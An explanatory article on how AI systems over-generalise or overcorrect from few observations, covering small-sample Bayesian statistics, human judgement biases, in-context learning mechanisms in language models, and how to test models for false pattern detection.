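# Over-generalisation from few observations in AI systems

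## What a few observations can and cannot show

Over-generalisation means applying a rule more widely or more confidently than the observations behind it support. AI systems risk this because they often have to act on very few observations, such as two similar requests from a user, one failed tool call, or a handful of examples in a prompt. The established statistics of small samples can determine much of what a system can justifiably conclude from them.

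A user orders coffee through a shopping assistant, a program that buys things for them, on two Mondays in a row. The orders are an apparent regularity, something that looks like a pattern in the observations so far, whether or not it is one. If the assistant takes them for a habit and starts ordering coffee every Monday unasked, it has over-generalised. A system can also overcorrect, which means changing its behaviour after an outcome by more than that outcome justified. An agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling other programs, overcorrects if it switches to a worse tool for the rest of a job because its search tool returned one error after working well all day.

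Neither program could have avoided mistakes by refusing to generalise. An assistant that learns nothing from the two Monday orders still predicts that next Monday will be like any other day. An agent that never gives up on a failing tool will keep calling one that has stopped working for good. Every learner has to go beyond its data, since the data never include the next case. Both mistakes are therefore matters of degree, and a system can also err the other way by ignoring evidence that should change what it does. The assistant should adjust its estimate after two Monday orders, but it has to judge by how much.

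### Two successes in two tries

Let *p* be the true share of Mondays on which this user orders coffee. The assistant should have had some belief about *p* before the two orders, and the natural source for it is the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. A learner's prior is the probability it gives a claim before an observation, and its posterior is the probability it gives the claim after taking the observation into account.

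For yes-or-no observations there is a convenient way to get from one to the other, which a technical note from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out. The learner states its prior as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which gives each possible value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). The probability of seeing *s* successes in *n* tries is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*s*). Multiply the two and the exponents simply add. The posterior is Beta(*a*+*s*, *b*+*n*−*s*), and its mean, the best single estimate of *p*, is

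(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The parameters *a* and *b* act as counts of successes and failures that the learner starts with. The flat prior, Beta(1,1), gives every value of *p* the same weight, and after two successes in two tries the estimate is 3/4. A sceptical prior, Beta(1,9), would suit a shop whose typical customer orders on one Monday in ten. With that prior, the same two orders give an estimate of 3/12, or 1/4.

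Someone who distrusts priors can instead ask which values of *p* are consistent with the data. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time over repeated use. For two successes in two tries, it runs from about 16% to 100%. The lower end can be checked by hand, since a user who orders on 15.8% of Mondays will order on both of two given Mondays about one time in forty (0.158² ≈ 0.025). So two orders rule out little beyond the possibility that the user almost never buys coffee on Mondays.

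| Successes in a row | Estimate, flat prior | Estimate, Beta(1,9) prior | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | none |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 16% to 100% |
| 10 | 92% | 55% | 69% to 100% |
| 50 | 98% | 85% | 93% to 100% |

The two priors give very different estimates after two observations and much closer ones after fifty. A sceptical prior can also underreact to evidence. In the last row, after fifty Mondays out of fifty, the Beta(1,9) estimate is still below the entire interval.

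### Shrinkage, and where the prior comes from

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. In CRAN's *Beta–Binomial Conjugacy for One Proportion*, a tutorial in the public archive for the statistical language R, the prior mean's weight is proportional to *a* + *b*, which the tutorial calls the prior sample size, and the observed frequency's weight is proportional to *n*. This weighting, known as shrinkage, pulls an estimate from few observations towards the base rate, and the pull weakens as observations accumulate. The University of Chicago's *Statistics Day 7* (2017) illustrates the need for shrinkage with Jeff Banister, a baseball player with one hit in one try. His batting average is 100%, but he should not be expected to sustain it.

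Baseball also supplied a fair test, because early predictions can be checked against the rest of the season. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 official turns at bat in 1970 and predicted each player's average for the remainder. They used the spread among the 18 players to estimate how much to shrink the averages toward the group mean, rather than picking a prior by hand, and kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from that mean. Measured on a transformed scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. The shrunken average was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

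One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, who hit .400 at first and .346 afterwards. The shrinkage estimate for him was .290. His earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter, so this group's average was the wrong base rate for him. A builder who shrinks the estimate for every user towards the average user will make the same error with unusual users.

A flat prior treats every value of an unknown probability as equally likely, so using one is still a choice. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), used this assumption to calculate how likely an event is to happen again after it has happened *n* times in a row. His result, (*n*+1)/(*n*+2), is called the rule of succession, and it is the formula above with *a* = *b* = 1 and no failures. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Five thousand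 years of history make 1,826,213 days, so the odds of another sunrise are 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The rule suits only those who know the count and nothing else, and people and AI assistants usually know more than that.

Another of Laplace's examples makes the same point with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Only two hypotheses remain possible, one white ball or two, and if they started out equally likely, the evidence now favours two by 4 to 1. The probability of a third white draw is then 9/10. Two successes in two tries can thus support estimates of 1/4, 3/4 or 9/10, depending on what the learner knew beforehand. With so few observations the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so a system that doesn't state its prior leaves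 out the most important number. NIST's default uninformative prior is the flat one, but it advises basing priors on substantial knowledge wherever possible and using uninformative ones only as a last resort.

### Why small samples look convincing

People who know this arithmetic still get it wrong. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked members of two professional psychology groups about an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a significant result (*z* = 2.23). They asked how likely a further 10 subjects, tested separately, were to give a significant result on the more lenient one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first sample suggested, the probability is a little under one half, because the expected *z* for half as many subjects is 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58,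 just short of the 1.645 that the test requires. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the high estimate to a belief that even a small sample closely resembles the population it comes from, which they ironically called the "law of small numbers".

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports how 95 undergraduates answered a question about two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the large hospital and about 15 in the small one. Over a year, which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Of the students, 21 chose the large hospital, 21 chose the small one, and 53 said about the same. The correct answer is the small one. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the small hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. Small samples produce lopsided results more often, so a perfect record over two observations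 is weak evidence of a pattern.

People seem to judge a sample by its proportions and neglect its size. "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" describes an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first sample is better evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% of it is red, compared with 60% of the second. But each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the counts matters. Starting from even odds, the small sample gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, and the large one gives 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

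People can also ignore base rates when they are given irrelevant details about a case. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the conditions by a factor of 5.44, but subjects gave essentially the same judgements in both. One sketch, of a married man of 30 named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and subjects in both conditions put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%. When they had no sketch, subjects used the base rate correctly.

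People sometimes underreact to evidence as well. In the urn problem, the odds they state are much less extreme than the correct ones, which psychologists call conservatism. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found errors in both directions in two incentivised experiments on coin flips. Participants overestimated the chance that short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated the chance that large samples would come out close to half heads. Someone who makes both errors trusts five observations too much and a thousand too little, so a general instruction to be more cautious would help only with the small samples.

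### Patterns that appear because someone searched

The arithmetic so far assumes that somebody asked about Mondays before seeing the orders, but the assistant noticed the Mondays only afterwards. If a user places two orders on random days, the chance that both fall on a Monday is 1 in 49, or about 2%. But the assistant would also have inferred a pattern from two Tuesdays, so the relevant chance is that both orders fall on the same weekday, which is 1 in 7. Once we count the other things it might have noticed, such as the same hour, the same brand or the day after payday, some match becomes hard to avoid.

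Suppose a system checks 100 independent patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing by luck. The probability that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and on average five do. Even with 14 patterns, at least one is more likely than not to appear. Real patterns overlap, which lowers these probabilities somewhat, but a system that can describe its data in words has far more than 100 patterns to choose from.

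Having many users makes coincidences more likely, as does looking for many patterns. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* estimates that close to 100,000 one-in-a-million surprises happen each year in the United States alone. If a million customers each place two orders on random days, about 143,000 of them will place both on the same weekday.

The crude remedy is to apply a stricter test to each pattern. If each of the hundred has to pass a test that a pattern produced by chance would pass only 0.05% of the time, the probability of any false alarm drops to about 5%. However, weak but genuine patterns then fail as well.

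Laplace observed that drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers seems ordinary, though it is as improbable as any other draw. A hundred heads in a row seems extraordinary because people sort outcomes into classes, and very few sequences are orderly. He thought it reasonable to look for a cause behind the heads, but for a different reason, which he illustrated with printed letters that spell "Constantinople" on a table. That arrangement is no less possible than any other, but someone who knows the word could easily have put the letters in that order, and they would hardly ever fall that way by chance. The case for a cause depends on how much more likely it makes the outcome than chance does, and on how plausible the cause was to begin with. Many people shop weekly, but hardly anyone buys coffee on dates that are prime numbers, so an assistant should need far more than two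 orders before concluding that a customer does.

### One bad result

The agent with the failed search call can use the same formulas. With a flat prior, which assumes no knowledge of the tool, one failure in one try lowers the estimated success rate from 1/2 to 1/3. But the agent does have some knowledge of the tool. If that knowledge is worth 19 successes and 1 failure, the estimate falls from 95% to about 90%, which is no reason to change to a worse tool.

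Besides estimating how often a tool fails, an agent has to judge whether an error means the tool has stopped working permanently. Suppose that 1% of tools are permanently broken and fail on every call, while working tools fail on 5% of calls. After one failure, the probability that the tool is broken rises from 1% to about 17%. After two independent failures it is 80%, and after three it is 99%. An agent that gives up on the tool after one error will therefore be wrong about five times in six, but after three errors it will almost always be right to give up.

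An error message's content can greatly reduce the number of failures needed to conclude that a tool is dead. Suppose a dead tool returns a notice that the service has closed on half its calls, and a working tool does so once in 10,000 calls. A single notice then raises the probability that the tool is dead from 1% to 98%. The notice is a diagnostic outcome, meaning a result that reveals something lasting about a choice or tool rather than a result of chance. Dropping the tool after one such notice is reasonable, so we cannot tell whether an agent overcorrected by counting failures alone.

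Treating every outcome as diagnostic leads to errors. One is outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including one about a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Of the eight students asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias.

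Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 692 online participants and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. Baron and Hershey had also tested a cleaner case, in which a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Readers knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, readers rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

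According to the same paper, outcomes should sometimes count. They can reveal what the decision-maker knew, if the person judging the decision doesn't already know, and they can correct beliefs about the odds in later, similar decisions. For example, drawing cards from an unknown deck gives information about its contents, which drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card does not. A tool's reliability is usually uncertain, like the contents of the unknown deck. The agent should therefore lower its estimate of that reliability a little after the failure, but should not conclude from the failure that calling the tool was a mistake.

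Chance can make overcorrection look successful. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually did better after harsh criticism of a rough landing and worse after praise for a smooth one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually bad landing is partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better whatever the instructor does, an effect called regression toward the mean. An agent that rewrites its approach after every bad run will see the same improvement and can easily credit the rewrite.

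### Repeated events with one cause

The 80% figure for a tool that has failed twice assumes that a sound tool's failures are independent. If the agent retries one second later, a temporary overload that broke the first call will probably break the second as well. If a sound tool that has just failed will fail an immediate retry 90% of the time, the second failure raises the probability that the tool is dead from 17% to only 18%. A retry an hour later would have been far more informative.

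If every pair among *m* observations has correlation *r*, their average is about as informative as the average of *m* / (1 + (*m*−1)*r*) independent observations. At a correlation of 0.5, ten observations are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of observations is more informative than two independent ones. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people feel most confident when their inputs agree, and that inputs agree most when they repeat one another, so redundancy raises confidence while lowering accuracy.

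Observations must have something in common with the case the learner wants to predict. Laplace remarked that past throws are no guide if somebody changes the coin each time. Two coffee orders are useful if they came from a routine that will continue next week. If both came from the same fortnight, when guests were staying in the house, they amount to roughly one observation of a situation that has ended.

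### What to ask of an inferred rule

Anyone judging a rule that a system has inferred should ask how many independent observations support it, how many patterns the system could have noticed, and what the base rate is. In the coffee example, suppose one customer in twenty orders on a fixed day of the week and the rest order on random days. Two orders on the same weekday, whichever day it is, raise the probability of a fixed day from 5% to 27%, so after two Monday orders luck is still the more likely explanation. A third order on that day raises the probability to 72%, and a fourth to 95%. How high it must be before the assistant orders unasked depends on how bad a wrong order would be.

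In practice, the number of possible patterns is the hardest of these figures to get. A log of orders shows how often the user bought coffee, and sales records give a base rate, but systems seldom record which other patterns they would have reported if the data had been different. Anyone judging a pattern usually has to estimate that number, and a high estimate is safer.

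## How language models infer a rule from examples in their context

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and these stay fixed while people use it. Even so, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth. Adapting to examples or feedback in the prompt without any change to the weights is called in-context learning.

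An assistant with two coffee orders in its prompt uses in-context learning to predict the third. Researchers explain this ability in two ways. One explanation describes parts of the network that copy earlier text, and the other treats the whole model as approximating Bayesian inference. Both could be true, since copying may be one of the ways the network approximates Bayesian inference. But they lead to different expectations about how a model will respond to two repetitions compared with twenty.

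### Copying what came next

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

Suppose the context is "Monday coffee Tuesday tea Monday". An attention head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "coffee" is marked as following "Monday". At the second "Monday", an induction head in a later layer attends to "coffee" because of that record and raises its probability as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "coffee" and the second "Monday" have no information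 in common until the earlier head adds the record.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and found that in models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using their context. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

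An induction head needs only one earlier occurrence, so on this account the first repetition should clearly raise the probability of the repeated text, and later ones should raise it further until it reaches a ceiling. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found roughly this pattern in a model with 750 million weights. After one earlier copy of a sentence, over 90% of its tokens became more probable. The probability kept rising with more copies and then levelled off. In a larger model, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A", and the probability of "A" rose from 3% to nearly 100%.

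Models also predicted strings of random words with near certainty after Yan and colleagues repeated them. This may be a reasonable inference rather than over-generalisation, because a random string that has recurred ten times word for word very probably recurs for a reason. The case is less clear-cut when only two tokens stay the same in each line and everything else is replaced at random. The second token's probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. The procedure doesn't account for base rates, so a coincidental pairing gains strength in the same way as a real one.

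Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning is explained by induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with function vector heads, which condense the examples in a prompt into an internal representation of the task. Disabling the function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights.

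The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. Many function vector heads also start out as induction heads during training. Copying therefore seems a good explanation of how a model continues a repeated log, but a poorer one of how it picks up a new task.

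Repeats don't have to match word for word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some induction heads copy whole words by meaning, separately from those that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have reproduced exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the mechanism grows more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle.

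### Inference over tasks met in training

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model infers a hidden concept behind its prompt and predicts accordingly. The tasks and kinds of text in its training data serve as the hypotheses, their frequency there as the prior, and the examples in the prompt as the evidence. The model does not have to calculate these probabilities explicitly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, training teaches the network to produce approximately the output that Bayes' rule would give. Training can also teach the network how much weight to give a set of examples.

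On this account, the effect of two examples depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand. For example, a prompt might list coin flips that repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. Each flip has a probability of one half if the coin is fair and 1 if a program is repeating the pattern, so each flip doubles the odds that a program produced the list. If those odds start at one in a million, they are four in a million after two flips. The probability of the program is under 2% after 14 flips, 51% after 20 and over 98% after 26. If its initial probability were instead one in ten, two flips would raise it to 31%, and 20 would make it practically certain.

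*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports such jumps in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, and some of its other versions. GPT-3.5 was given sequences of coin flips that followed one of nine simple patterns and asked whether a random process had produced them. With few flips in the prompt, the model gave "random" a high probability. Past a certain length, which differed from pattern to pattern, it quickly switched to favouring "non-random". When asked to continue the sequence instead, it moved from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. Other versions of the model switched at different points, and most earlier versions did not learn the patterns at all.

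The model's "random" flips contained fewer long runs of heads or tails than chance would produce. A simple formula that steers the average of the last five flips towards the requested rate partly reproduced this pattern. When asked for a coin with exactly 50% tails, GPT-3.5 and later models mostly alternated heads and tails. So a model's assumptions about random sequences can be wrong before it is given any evidence, which matters when it has to judge whether chance or a cause produced some events.

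A later study found the same S-shaped curve outside coin flips. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 examples of a behaviour it would not normally show. The behaviour changed slowly, then suddenly, and then levelled off. A Bayesian formula predicted the probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on data it had not been fitted to. In that formula, though, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so twenty examples carry less than ten times the weight of two.

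A language model may behave the same after two, five and ten examples, then change completely at fifteen. A test with one short prompt can therefore miss a rule that the model would follow if the prompt contained more examples.

### How closely models follow the arithmetic

Coin flips let researchers compare a model's predictions with a known probability. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the models the coin's bias in words helped little. Models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the prompt stated, and tuned models did only somewhat better. Three example flips brought the predictions much closer to the true rate, though some gap remained even after a hundred.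 Developers who state a base rate in a prompt therefore shouldn't assume that the model will use it.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the models gave recent flips more weight. They described this with the beta formula from the previous section and one addition, which is to multiply both running counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new flip. The factors that best fitted eight models ran from 0.31 to 0.91. Starting from a flat prior, the factors for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B imply these chances of heads on the next flip:

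| Version of the formula | After 2 heads | After 20 heads | After 20 heads, then 1 tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flips count equally | 75% | 95% | 91% |
| Base model (factor 0.88) | 77% | 99% | 87% |
| Instruction-tuned model (factor 0.47) | 89% | nearly 100% | 47% |

With the lowest factor in the table, two heads count for too much, and a single tail then nearly cancels the effect of twenty heads. A short memory would thus cause both over-generalisation and overcorrection. This interpretation calls for some caution because Gupta and colleagues fitted the factors to sequences in which the probability of heads changed halfway through from 75% to 25%. Discounting old flips makes sense if the coin may change but is a mistake if it stays the same, and it is often unclear from a prompt which is the case.

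A model's size affects the direction of its error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed 100 coin flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights and compared their predictions with the beta formula's estimates from a flat prior. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but frequently overshot, giving probabilities near 0% or 100% when the formula's estimate was far from either. Presenting the same flips one per turn instead of all at once also changed the predictions, most of all in the small models.

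None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The method needs the probability that a model assigns to each token, which Gupta and colleagues say they could not obtain from closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is Bayesian. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and gives heads a probability of 70%. It then generates further flips and adds them to its context. These flips carry no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian learner's prediction, averaged over many such runs, would stay at 70%. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that models satisfy it over short runs but not over longer ones, because their predictions drift. The Bayesian account may therefore describe learning from a few examples fairly well but describe a long session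 poorly.

A model's own output can act as evidence. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined voice models that listen and speak at the same time and sometimes get stuck repeating a word. The repeated word had already become more frequent before the loop began. When the researchers inserted the new word "purple" into the context, the models repeated it, and more insertions led to more repetition. An agent's context also includes its own messages. If an agent sees a tool fail once but writes three times that the tool is unreliable, the later statements may add weight to that conclusion.

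Even where the Bayesian account fits, it doesn't give the user a usable prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the hypotheses behind a model's in-context learning are implicit, and that nobody understands or controls them well. The paper proposes training a model to take its prior from related datasets in the same prompt. With an ordinary model, a builder has to estimate the prior by checking what the model predicts before it has any examples.

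### Narrow rules and broad ones

A model has to decide how far a rule extends, as well as whether there is one. If a prompt lists Austin, Dallas and Houston, the examples fit both "Texas cities" and "US cities". Suppose there are 100 US cities, ten of them in Texas. A random draw from the Texas cities picks any given one with a probability of 1/10, while a random draw from all the US cities picks it with a probability of 1/100. Each Texas city in the prompt therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "Texas cities" by ten. If "US cities" starts out 50 times as likely as "Texas cities", it still leads by 5 to 1 after one city. After two cities, "Texas cities" leads by 2 to 1, and after three by 20 to 1.

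Under the size principle, the smaller a category is, the more probable it makes the examples it contains. If a category has *k* members and the examples are random draws from it, with repeats allowed, the probability of *n* particular examples is 1/*k*^*n*. Three Texan cities in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if they were drawn from the whole country. The same calculation applies to the coffee orders in the previous section, where one day of the week is the narrow category and all seven days are the broad one.

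The inference depends heavily on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone set out to pick Texan cities and then checked that each belonged to the category. They would have listed Texan cities whether the category was "Texan cities" or "US cities", so each example leaves the odds unchanged, and "US cities" remains 50 times as likely as "Texan cities" after three examples or thirty. An assistant can easily create the same situation by searching a user's history for past orders that resemble today's request. The orders it finds will resemble each other because of the search, so their similarity is not evidence that the user has a narrow habit.

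In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply the size principle. They told a model that a computer program had produced numbers up to 100, such as 2, 16 and 4, and asked whether the program would also produce another number. These three numbers are among both the 50 even numbers and the seven powers of 2 in that range, so the size principle favours the powers of 2 by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. They compared the models' answers with those of 606 people and ran a similar test with cities.

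People increasingly preferred the narrowest category as the list grew. With the plain question, the five models mostly did not, and many did no better than a program that answers at random or always says yes. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people. Only GPT-4o improved a little once it had three or four examples. The models over-generalised by extending the list to numbers that a person would have left out.

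GPT-4o could identify the numbers' properties almost perfectly when asked about them directly, so ignorance of those properties did not fully explain its answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues then put the properties into the prompt, stating, for example, that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With this information, GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. Worked examples that showed reasoning about the properties before giving an answer helped it in a similar way. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well consider such properties without being prompted. In any case, a developer can easily have the system list several rules that fit the examples, from narrow to broad, before it chooses one.

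### Why nobody can simply remove the tendency

Language models learn to continue repetition because doing so helps them predict real text. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two quantities that may affect whether induction heads form: how often tokens recur within a context, and how reliably the same token follows them when they recur. A model infers an over-general rule when it applies what it learned about repetition to a prompt where the repetition was accidental.

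Few-shot prompting, which teaches a model a task with a handful of examples, works for the same reason. Yan and colleagues gave a model sample questions from a multiple-choice exam, then replaced the wording of the questions and options with random tokens. The model still learned to answer with A, B, C or D, because the repeated option letters and the word "Answer:" were enough to teach the format. When they replaced those repeated parts instead, the model lost much of this ability.

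The drawback appeared when Yan and colleagues rearranged the options so that D was the right answer in all five examples. Accuracy on test questions whose answer was D rose from 60% with balanced examples to 77%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 64% to 58%. Although every example was correct, the model had picked up a preference for D that had nothing to do with the subject. Placing an irrelevant polite phrase before each D answer had a similar but smaller effect. Yan and colleagues recommend examples that are balanced across the possible answers and contain no needless repetition. They also found that the effect of repetition grew with model size, so a larger model won't necessarily solve the problem.

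Removing the parts of a model that cause over-generalisation would also damage its ability to learn from its context. A model without its function vector heads does much worse at learning from examples, and one without its token-copying heads can't reliably reproduce a name or a line of code. Having fewer induction heads also doesn't necessarily reduce copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in way to copy from their context. Measured on a test sequence, these models developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better.

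Narrower corrections are possible. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences and penalised it for giving them high probabilities. The model then got stuck in loops less often and predicted ordinary text as well as before. They penalised only whole repeated sentences, not names and set phrases, which have good reason to recur. This worked because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Two coffee orders on a Monday are harder to handle, because the prompt looks the same whether they reflect a habit or a coincidence.

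## Testing whether a model finds patterns in chance events

A null test gives a model data with no pattern, so the right response is to change nothing. Any rule the model reports or acts on is a false alarm. False alarms are rarely this easy to identify in real logs, because nobody knows for certain whether a regularity there came from chance.

### Building a null test

Suppose a developer wants to test whether the shopping assistant infers weekly habits from chance. A short program can generate a thousand order histories, placing each order on a random weekday. The assistant reads each history and decides whether to set up a repeat order, and a second program counts how often it does. Some histories should contain coincidences that resemble a weekly habit, since the model is unlikely to make the error without them. Code is a better judge here than another language model, which might make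 the same mistake.

Even a perfect reasoner would raise a few false alarms. If every history has four orders, about one in 343 will have all four on the same weekday by chance, and a fixed shopping day is then the more likely explanation under the formula in the first section. The developer should run the same histories through that formula and compare the assistant's false alarms with the formula's rather than with zero.

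A model that never reports a pattern gets a perfect score on data with no real pattern. The test therefore needs a positive control, such as histories that contain a real weekly habit. It also needs histories without any coincidences, to show what the model does when nothing suggests a pattern.

The answer format can also produce false positives. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three models picked the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. If the first option is "yes, there is a pattern", that preference will look like over-generalisation. Samanta and colleagues dealt with this in their coin-flip tests by asking each question several times, with each answer appearing in every position, and averaging the results.

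The number of runs also matters. Zero false alarms in 60 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, while zero in 12 runs is consistent with a rate of up to about 24%.

### Causes that make no difference

Many of the rules that an agent might infer are about causes, such as "clearing the cache makes this website work". Psychologists test people's judgement of causes with the contingency task. Participants see a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome follows or doesn't, and then rate how well the cause works. The measure of the right answer is

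ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause),

the outcome's frequency when the cause is present minus its frequency when the cause is absent. Suppose an agent's log contains these 50 calls to a website:

| | Call succeeded | Call failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache cleared first | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Cache not cleared | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Success followed clearing the cache 36 times, but ΔP is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 because calls succeeded at the same rate without it. The two coincided so often only because both are common. An agent that remembers only its successes and what it did before them will conclude that clearing the cache helps. To avoid this mistake, it also has to look at the ten calls where it did nothing.

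Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to three models of the time. They wrote 1,000 scenarios with a ΔP of zero, each listing whether 20 to 100 patients had taken a medicine and whether they had recovered. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". In a follow-up with the same main title, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put each scenario to the same models ten times.

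| Model | Mean rating, 2024 | Zero ratings, 2024 | Mean rating, 2025 | Zero ratings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | 0% | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The second paper's results for a single run at the models' default settings match the 2024 figures to the second decimal, so it is not an independent replication.

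The test is too strict because it counts every rating above zero as an illusion. In one scenario, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who didn't. Three recoveries in six are consistent with a true recovery rate from 12% to 88%, so a careful reader could not rule out that the medicine helps somewhat. It is equally possible that the medicine does harm, but the scale has no negative ratings, so any uncertainty raises the rating. This could justify a rating of 10, but not one of 75.

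Prior knowledge might also explain some high ratings, but it can't be the main explanation. One of the pairs was paracetamol and fever, and a model that has read about paracetamol has good reason to think it works, whatever 32 records show. But in the 2025 study, ratings for invented medicines such as "Glimber" were no lower, and if anything slightly higher.

A more serious problem is that neither study included a medicine that worked. GPT-4o-Mini might have given about 75 to any medicine, which would mean that it ignored the records rather than saw a pattern in them, and that fault would need a different remedy. Carro and colleagues suggest adding scenarios with positive and negative contingencies and letting the models reason before they answer. The prompts allowed only a number as the answer, so the models couldn't write out counts for the four groups. A current model that can do so, or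 run a few lines of code, would probably do much better, but these two studies can't show that.

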